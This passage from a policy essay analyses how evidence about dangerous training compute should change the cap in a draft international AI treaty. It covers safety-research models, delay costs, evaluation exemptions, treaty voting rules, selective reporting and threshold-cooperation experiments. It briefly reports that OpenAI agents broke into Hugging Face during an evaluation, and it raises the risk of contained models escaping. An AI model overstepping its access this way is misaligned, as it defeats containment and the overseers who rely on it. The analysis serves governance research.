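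The model also leaves out much of the treaty problem. It has one regulator and one firm that obeys, with no rival states or hidden data centres. The permitted level in the model never falls, whereas a FLOP cap has to fall as training methods improve. These are consistent if the permitted level stands for capability, because the FLOP cap could then fall each year while the most capable AI system it allowed stayed equally capable.

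Koh and Sanguanmoo also consider a technology that can become safer over time as people develop protective measures. Their results still hold in this case, and waiting is worth more because it provides both knowledge of the danger and protection against it.

### How much protection a delay buys

How much protection waiting provides depends on how productive safety research is, and nobody has measured that. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, treats this productivity as the main unknown. In his model, an AI company divides its computing power among serving customers, research into more capable AI systems, and safety research. Safety research builds a stock of knowledge that makes every later system less dangerous.

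The regulator promises to cap the monthly risk of catastrophe. It also promises that no advance in capability will arrive more than twelve months late, so that a rival doesn't overtake. Gan asks how productive safety research must be for the regulator to keep both promises.

His scenario covers the period from an AI that fully automates software engineering to one that beats top experts at almost everything. At full speed, this takes 18 months and carries a 75% risk of catastrophe. Without any protection, the final model would be about 57 times as dangerous as the ceiling allows, so safety research must halve the danger about 5.8 times. If productivity has the value that Gan fitted to the scenario, and all computing power goes to safety, each halving takes 2.9 months and the whole job takes 17.2 months. The company has 30 months, the original 18 plus the permitted delay of 12. Therefore,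 no policy can guarantee both the ceiling and the limit on delay if productivity might be below 0.57 (17.2/30) of the fitted value.

That calculation leaves no computing power for building the more capable models. Gan then describes a policy that would work in practice, in which the company does only safety research for a year and then repeats its original development path a year late. Because its computing power has quadrupled, development takes an eighth of it instead of half, and the rest can go to safety. The company can keep both promises this way if productivity is at least 0.69 of the fitted value. If productivity is between 0.57 and 0.69 of that value, it is unknown whether any policy would work.

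| Policy | Productivity, relative to the fitted value | Risk of catastrophe | Loss of customer services over five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 1 | 75% | none |
| A year of safety research, then all spare computing power to safety | 0.69 | 8% | 13% |
| The same policy | 1 | 2% | 13% |
| Cheapest policy of this type that keeps both promises | 1 | 8% | 4.1% |

The cost falls from 13% to 4.1% because the regulator uses a different policy, with 7.5 months of safety research at the start and more computing power for customers afterwards. It can choose this policy only if it can rule out safety research being less productive than the fitted value. As with onset compute in the cap example, evidence that gives a better lower bound lets the regulator relax its precautions.

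The inputs are judgements. Gan took the 75% and the 18 months from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. He fitted productivity to the group's guess that a system of risk assessments and limits would cut the risk to about 40%. Other forecasters put the danger much lower, and surveys of AI researchers give medians of 5% to 10%. The policy also depends on early safety work still protecting much more capable models. If half of that knowledge did not carry over to them, the fitted productivity would not be enough.

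In the model, delay can also increase risk, because existing AI systems carry a risk for every month that people use them. With the usual amount of safety research, a pause stops reducing risk about 16 months into the 18-month period. By then the current AI system is already dangerous, and new knowledge can do little to prevent harm. If safety research achieved nothing, one policy that slows development by reserving computing power for customers and safety would raise the risk of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points.

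### The case against waiting

If advanced AI would save lives, waiting for it means that more people die. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a dangerous operation. About 170,000 people die every day, many of them from ageing and disease, which a superintelligence might be able to cure.

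Bostrom assumes the average person now has 40 years left, and would have about 1,400 if medicine could keep everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old. If the only choice were to build superintelligence now or never, building it would increase life expectancy as long as the chance that it killed everyone was below 97%.

A treaty with a cap offers a third choice, building it later and more safely. Bostrom finds that a delay is often worthwhile, but usually for a few years at most unless the initial risk is very high and safety research is slow. Longer delays are harder to justify because people keep dying while they wait. In his figures, the average person has about a 2.5% chance of dying each year. If the risk from AI is between 10% and 20%, a year's delay has to cut that risk by about two percentage points to be worthwhile.

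By this standard, the 2.6% risk of raising the cap from 10^24 to 10^24.5 would roughly break even if crossing the onset killed everyone and the larger models brought the medical benefits a year closer. A year is a lot to expect from such a small increase. A body that could remove most of the risk by waiting a year for a good test should still wait.

Bostrom also expects safety research to speed up sharply once researchers have the actual system to study. He therefore often favors developing the technology quickly and then pausing for some months or a few years before using it widely. During the pause, developers would test the system and use the results to decide when to proceed. He assumes fairly weak tests, which can detect a terrible system but can't reliably distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% risk.

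This conflicts with Barnett's advice to stop before anyone trains a dangerous model. Which approach is better depends on whether a developer can hold such a model safely while studying it. If so, pausing after training provides evidence that can't be obtained any other way. But that pause comes too late if the model might escape or be stolen, or if rivals wouldn't believe it was under control.

Bostrom also lists ways a pause could do harm. Work might move to secret projects or less careful countries. Chips and algorithms might keep improving, so capabilities would jump when the pause ends. A temporary halt might become permanent. The danger of a jump applies to compute caps in particular, and suggests that a body lifting a long-standing cap should do so gradually, even if it has good evidence.

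The calculation counts only people alive today. In the online forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom stresses that he has set aside the goal of minimising existential risk and that an overall judgement would have to include other important factors. Giving weight to future generations would favour longer delays. Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, reads the paper as mostly an argument for rushing and calls that position "abhorrent" in present circumstances.

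Most of the benefits of a higher cap would be less dramatic than a cure for ageing. A cap deprives people of useful models, and Scher and colleagues expect their treaty to impose costs on industry and financial markets as well. These losses grow each year the cap stays in place, and a body that ignored them would have no reason to seek evidence.

### Exemptions for safety evaluations

A regulator can reduce the conflict between waiting and learning by letting a few evaluators do work that it forbids to everyone else. Under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, the technical body may authorise exceptions for safety evaluations, including training runs above the 10^24 FLOP cap, which it would oversee. Inspectors could also gather evidence from monitored runs below the cap by asking for copies of a model during training and testing them.

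An exempt run at 10^24.5 FLOP would be as likely to cross the onset as a commercial run of the same size with the same methods. But one model in a guarded facility, which nobody uses for ordinary work, should be less likely to cause a catastrophe than dozens of models on the open market. If containment failed one time in twenty, the 2.6% risk would fall to about 0.13%. Testers would also be looking for the danger instead of waiting for it to appear.

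Suppose their tests find nothing, and would miss a real danger 5% of the time. With a 1% tolerance, the general cap could rise from 10^24.2 to about 10^24.6 FLOP. That is almost as large a rise as if every developer had trained at 10^24.5 FLOP and survived, and testing exposes the world to far less risk.

The one-in-twenty figure is invented, and real containment could be worse. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face during a safety-related evaluation. Barnett's problem also remains, because the state hosting the run could keep a copy of the model, and its rivals would know that. A site with inspectors from both the United States and China would make copying harder, but someone could still extract the model from the chips.

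An exemption could also become a loophole, since it is hard to tell safety research from research into more capable models. A companion paper, *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026), finds that committing to a fixed division of computing power before knowing how safety research works has little downside, unless the safety work also advances capability. An exemption should therefore cover a specified test on a model of a specified size, and exempt runs should follow the approved training methods, as other monitored runs do.

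Evaluators could start without an exemption by testing existing models above the cap with the best available elicitation and training them further within the treaty's limit of 10^23 FLOP. A new run above the cap would be worth its risk only if those tests left open a question that evaluators could answer by studying a larger model.

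## Whether a treaty body would act on the evidence

The calculations so far assume that the treaty body changes the cap whenever the evidence justifies it. In practice, members can refuse to change it, so the value of a study depends on the voting rules as well as the science.

### Who can change the cap

In the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, the United States and China are at first the only members of an Executive Council, which oversees the technical body. The council appoints a Director-General for four years and can recall them. The Director-General can propose a new cap, but either country can veto it. If inaction "poses a security risk", the Director-General can change the cap immediately, but the change lapses after thirty days unless both countries approve it.

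In practice, this exception mostly applies to lowering the cap, because a cap that is too high is plainly a security risk, while one that is too low mainly deprives people of useful models. Scher and colleagues see the consensus requirement as protection against short-term pressure to relax the rules. This protection is valuable because a mistaken increase may be impossible to undo.

Requiring both countries to approve a higher cap makes reassuring results less valuable. In the earlier example of raising the cap to 10^26 FLOP, a test that missed the danger 5% of the time was worth 4. Suppose each country would approve a justified rise 70% of the time, independently of the other. Both would then approve it only 49% of the time. The test would be worth about 2, so it would no longer be worth running if it cost 3.

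The body would respond quickly to an alarming result, but the response might not last. Suppose the current cap brings a benefit of 10, and there is a 0.5% chance that it is already above the onset, which would cause a loss of 1,000 at some point in the next three years. A flawless test is worth 5 if the body would lower the cap for all three years after a bad result. If one country refused to extend the Director-General's order, the order would lapse after thirty days, less than 3% of that time, and the test would be worth about 0.14. The thirty days might still help by giving others time to persuade that country.

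So for a month the draft favours lowering the cap, and after that it favours leaving the cap alone. Leaving it alone would let the risk grow, because better algorithms make a fixed cap riskier. The earlier cap of 10^24.7 FLOP carried a 1% risk when the body set it. At the middle rate of algorithmic progress, with no research restrictions, the median would fall from 10^27 to about 10^25.9 FLOP after one year. The width would grow from 1.0 to 1.07, because the rate is uncertain, and the risk would be about 13%. After three years, with a median of about 10^23.6 FLOP and a width of 1.51, the risk would be about 76%. A country that wanted more capable models could get them by blocking every reduction.

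### The dispute over procedures and exits

Other proposals leave more of this open. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario that Gan used, published a plan called *AI 2040: Plan A*. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) describes it as an international effort to control the pace of AI development. Governments could see how computing power was used in each other's countries, and the United States and China would each be able to destroy the other's AI chips.

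One critic objected that, short of such destruction, the plan has hardly any procedure for deciding what to allow. In the scenario, nations decide whether a training practice is safe by a majority weighted by bargaining power. The critic doubted that leaders would expose their economies to a rival without rules for settling disagreements. Radar can detect a missile launch, but warnings about dangerous AI would come from experts who often disagree.

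One of the plan's authors replied that the team had debated how much structure to include and would welcome a better design. The author thought transparency and mutual deterrence would improve on the present situation even if governments had to improvise case by case. The critic answered that the lack of structure would itself discourage governments from signing. The critic has the stronger case on the narrower question of what evidence is worth, because under the plan nobody could tell in advance which findings would change what governments allowed.

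Some supporters of Plan A complain that MIRI's treaty provides no way to end its restrictions. The treaty's defenders reply that it creates a body that can relax the rules once researchers produce credible safety cases, and that people who know more should settle the details later. One Plan A supporter responded that the treaty would then become much like Plan A, after its research restrictions had slowed the safety work needed to relax the rules.

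Scher and colleagues suggest conditions for lifting the restrictions, including a safety field with years of success, agreement that its methods work, and strong controls on misuse. None of these conditions is about how much training compute makes AI dangerous. The technical body can also revise the cap before the restrictions are lifted, and may require tests to inform its decision, but MIRI's draft treaty doesn't specify which results would justify a change.

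### Extra scrutiny for unwelcome results

Without an agreed standard, people tend to examine unwelcome results more closely than welcome ones. *The reproducibility crisis meets stock assessment science* (Satterthwaite, 2023) shows how this can bias scientific advice even when every study is unbiased.

Satterthwaite simulated two million fish stock assessments, each as likely to be too high as too low. Simulated reviewers then sent some back for a second unbiased assessment. When they chose assessments at random, nothing changed. When they chose the least accurate ones in both directions, the results became more precise and stayed unbiased. But when they sent back only the assessments that most underestimated the safe catch, the assessments became too high on average, because the worst overestimates were never redone.

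Redoing about 10% of assessments was enough to cancel the usual buffer at a 45% tolerance if most of the error came from choices made in the particular assessment, and redoing about 20% was enough if half of it did. These figures assume that reviewers can pick out the worst errors, so the real bias is probably smaller. Two studies that compared successive assessments of the same stocks found no bias, though they may have been unable to detect a small one. There is a motive to scrutinize pessimistic assessments more. After people raised concerns about such scrutiny in 2021, a voting member of the Pacific council called it logical.

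A cap with a strict tolerance would withstand this bias quite well. Suppose a study estimates onset compute with a typical error of one power of ten, and the body sets the cap 2.33 powers of ten below the estimate. The cap will then be too high 1% of the time. The table shows what happens if the body receives a biased selection of independent results.

| What the body receives | Average increase in the cap due to bias | Chance that the cap is too high |
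|---|---|---|
| One result, whatever it is | none | 1% |
| One result, after a repeat if it was among the fifth that are most too low | 1.9 times | 1.2% |
| The higher of two results | 3.7 times | 2% |
| The highest of five results | 15 times | 4.9% |

Repeating the studies that gave low results barely increases the risk, because it seldom produces an estimate that is far too high. Running several studies and reporting only the most favourable one increases the risk much more.

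### When developers withhold results

Developers could skew the evidence because they hold most of the data, and they have a reason to, since they would profit from a higher cap. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) asked 166 experts about setting limits on AI. The experts generally agreed that conflicts of interest could distort the process, and that companies might underestimate risks, deliberately or not, to stay below a threshold. The survey recorded opinions, so it doesn't show how often either happens. Most of the experts also thought that neither companies nor governments should set thresholds alone, whereas MIRI's draft treaty gives the final decision to two governments.

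A small amount of selective reporting can make a good test useless. In the example, the test that misses danger 5% of the time is worth 4 when the body sees every result. If a developer can run the test twice and submit only the better result, a dangerous model will pass almost 10% of the time, assuming the errors are independent. That is above the 9% the body could tolerate, so the test is worth nothing.

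The body could require developers to register every test before running it, and could treat a missing result as a bad one. Developers with reassuring results would then have a strong reason to share them. But some have legitimate reasons to keep evidence secret. Anthropic, for example, said the evidence it redacted from METR's assessment could speed up other developers' progress. In such cases, inspectors could examine the data in confidence.

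Under Scher and colleagues' draft treaty, developers would have to give inspectors supervised access to all the code and data before a monitored training run. But the treaty's technical body could require tests only on models that developers train, or train further, under the treaty. It would need similar powers over the large models that already exist, which could provide some of the best evidence for raising the cap.

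### How a known threshold affects cooperation

Free and accurate information can't leave a lone decision-maker worse off, because they can always ignore it. Among rivals, information also changes what the others do, so it can hurt them. It can also help them if it gives each a reason to trust the rest.

The economist Scott Barrett (not the Barrett who estimated the value of asteroid research) argues in *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes* that a treaty can hold when countries know where catastrophe begins. If avoiding it is well worth the cost, each country will then do its share as long as it expects the others to do theirs.

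In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) tested this with 400 students at the University of Magdeburg, who played in groups of ten. Each player had €11, enough to buy ten chips at €0.10 each and ten at €1 each. Every chip paid each group member €0.05. If the group bought too few, each player lost €15 from a separate fund. Before buying, the players proposed a group target and pledged their own contributions, but neither was binding.

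Each of the four versions of the game had ten groups. When the players knew that their group needed 150 chips, eight of the ten groups avoided the loss. When the size of the loss was uncertain but the threshold was still 150, all ten did. When the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200, all ten groups failed, as did all ten when both the threshold and the loss were uncertain. With an uncertain threshold, the players proposed higher targets but bought only about half as many chips.

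Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, then looked at how much certainty was necessary. Suppose everyone else is buying enough chips to reach the top of the range. A player who buys one fewer of the expensive chips saves €1 and gives up €0.05, for a gain of €0.95. If the range is R chips wide, this raises the chance of losing €15 by 1/R. Cheating doesn't pay as long as

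15/R ≥ 0.95

which means that R can be at most about 15.8. The theory therefore predicts that cooperation can survive a range of 10 chips but not one of 20. The experiment had 500 students, with ten groups for each range.

| Chips needed | Groups certain to avoid the loss | Players who gave at least what they pledged |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
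| 135 to 165 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

The first and last rows match the 2012 results, so the two papers probably share those groups and are not fully independent.

In a real treaty, evidence would arrive after the parties had formed habits. Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025), in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, had 240 people play a ten-round version of the game in groups of six. Some groups knew the threshold was $120, while the rest knew only that it was between $0 and $240. Halfway through, some of the groups that knew only the range unexpectedly learned that it had narrowed.

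Groups that knew the threshold had an average 90% chance of avoiding the loss, compared with 42% for groups that stayed uncertain. Narrowing the range to within 30% of $120 made no difference (38%). When the range was narrowed to within 10%, the chance was 61% and contributions in the second half rose significantly, but the improvement in the chance of success could have been luck.

No study of onset compute will come close to that precision. An excellent one might leave a width of half a power of ten, which means a typical error of a factor of three. But the precision needed depends on the stakes. If the players had stood to lose €95 instead of €15, the same formula would allow cooperation even with a range of 100 chips. Leaders who believed that crossing the onset would kill everyone might cooperate despite enormous uncertainty, while leaders who doubted the danger would need a much better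 estimate.

A compute cap also differs from the game, where players could make up for each other's shortfalls. If one state trains a catastrophic model, the others' restraint doesn't help, so a state that believes in the danger has less to gain from cheating. A treaty can also punish cheats. Barrett and Dannenberg point to the trade restrictions that helped the Montreal Protocol protect the ozone layer. MIRI's draft would similarly deny AI chips to countries that don't join.

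### How a published estimate could help a cheat

Some dangerous capabilities, such as automating AI research or carrying out cyberattacks, are also valuable to whoever has them, so the earlier assumption that everyone wants to avoid the threshold does not always hold. A state planning to break the treaty in secret could use a published estimate of where such a capability begins as a target for how much compute to train with.

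The evidence would also show a state whether a secret training run was feasible. By MIRI's figures for the H100 chip, a run of 10^27 FLOP lasting 100 days would take about 117,000 chips, and Scher and colleagues think that a data centre of that size is hard to hide. A run of 10^25 FLOP in the same time would take about 1,200 chips, and they are unsure whether inspectors could find a site that small. A state that expected to need 10^27 FLOP might therefore decide not to try, but might change its mind if it learned that 10^25 was enough.

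A precise estimate can also encourage states to go up to the limit. In the 2012 experiment, groups that knew the threshold bought 151 chips on average, which left almost no margin. Two groups failed, each because one player gave far less than they had pledged.

But secrecy would be hard to maintain. The draft requires the technical body to pass everything it learns to the United States and China, the two countries best placed to carry out a secret run. Other countries could calculate the body's median estimate from its cap. For example, if the body publishes a cap of 10^24.7 FLOP, a risk tolerance of 1% and a width of 1.0, its median estimate must be 10^27 FLOP.

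The case for publishing an estimate is strongest when no state could control the danger, because the estimate then works as a deterrent. For capabilities that states might want, the body could publish the cap and whether models passed its tests, and show the detailed estimates only to inspectors. In either case it should keep the training methods secret, since they would help someone trying to cheat more than the FLOP figure would.

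### A rule agreed in advance

Many of these problems would be smaller if the parties agreed beforehand how evidence would change the cap. Suppose the cap is 10^24 FLOP and each country appoints its own team of testers. The rule might look like this, with illustrative numbers.

| Result | Who has to find it | Change to the cap |
|---|---|---|
| A model trained with less than ten times the cap has a listed dangerous capability | Either team, in a demonstration that the other can repeat | Falls immediately to a tenth of that model's compute |
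| Models trained with 10^25 FLOP by the best approved methods have none of the listed capabilities | Both teams, each with a measured miss rate of 10% or less | Rises to 10^24.5 |
| Training methods have improved over the past year | Both teams, by repeating the same tests | Falls by the measured improvement |
| A developer withholds registered results | Either team | Cannot rise |

Requiring both teams to clear a model is a more useful safeguard than a political veto, which blocks safe and unsafe rises in the cap alike. Suppose each team misses a danger 10% of the time and raises a false alarm in 10% of safe cases. In the example of a cap at 10^26, one such team's verdict is worth nothing. If both must clear the model and their errors are independent, they both miss the danger 1% of the time, and together their verdicts are worth about 6.3. Teams that used the same methods would gain much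 less.

The best argument for such a rule is that the countries would choose it before they knew whom the results would favour. Developers and funders would also know which studies could change the cap, and there would be less room for biased scrutiny. Satterthwaite recommends settling the data and the standards of review at the start, and judging a study by the strength of its evidence rather than by its consequences. The Mid-Atlantic council's scientists, for example, reconsider their advice only if someone finds new data or an error.

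Lifland and colleagues propose something similar for the United States, where the government would measure the capabilities of the most advanced models and use the results to adjust how much computing power companies must reserve for customers and safety research. Some of the tests would be private so that companies couldn't train for them. They would prefer to limit risk directly, for example to 1% a month, but warn that risk assessments are subjective and so easier for a malicious or incompetent government to abuse. This risk of abuse is a reason to tie the cap to demonstrations that others can repeat.

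The main argument against a fixed rule is that it covers only the dangers its drafters thought of. A model might pass every listed test and still be dangerous in a new way, and an automatic rise would go ahead regardless. Developers would also have a strong incentive to do well on the tests without making their models safer, and tests that are demanding today may be too easy in two years. Negotiators might spend so long on the numbers that they delayed the treaty. The rule also could not bind a country determined to leave, although the draft requires such a country to give twelve months' notice and surrender or destroy its large chip clusters.

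These objections apply mostly to automatic rises. A mistaken reduction deprives people of some useful models until the next round of tests, while a mistaken rise may be permanent. So the body could make reductions automatic and delay each rise by, say, ninety days. During the delay, either country could object, but only by presenting new data, a specific error or a danger missing from the list. Both teams would then test the models again, and the cap would rise if they cleared them.
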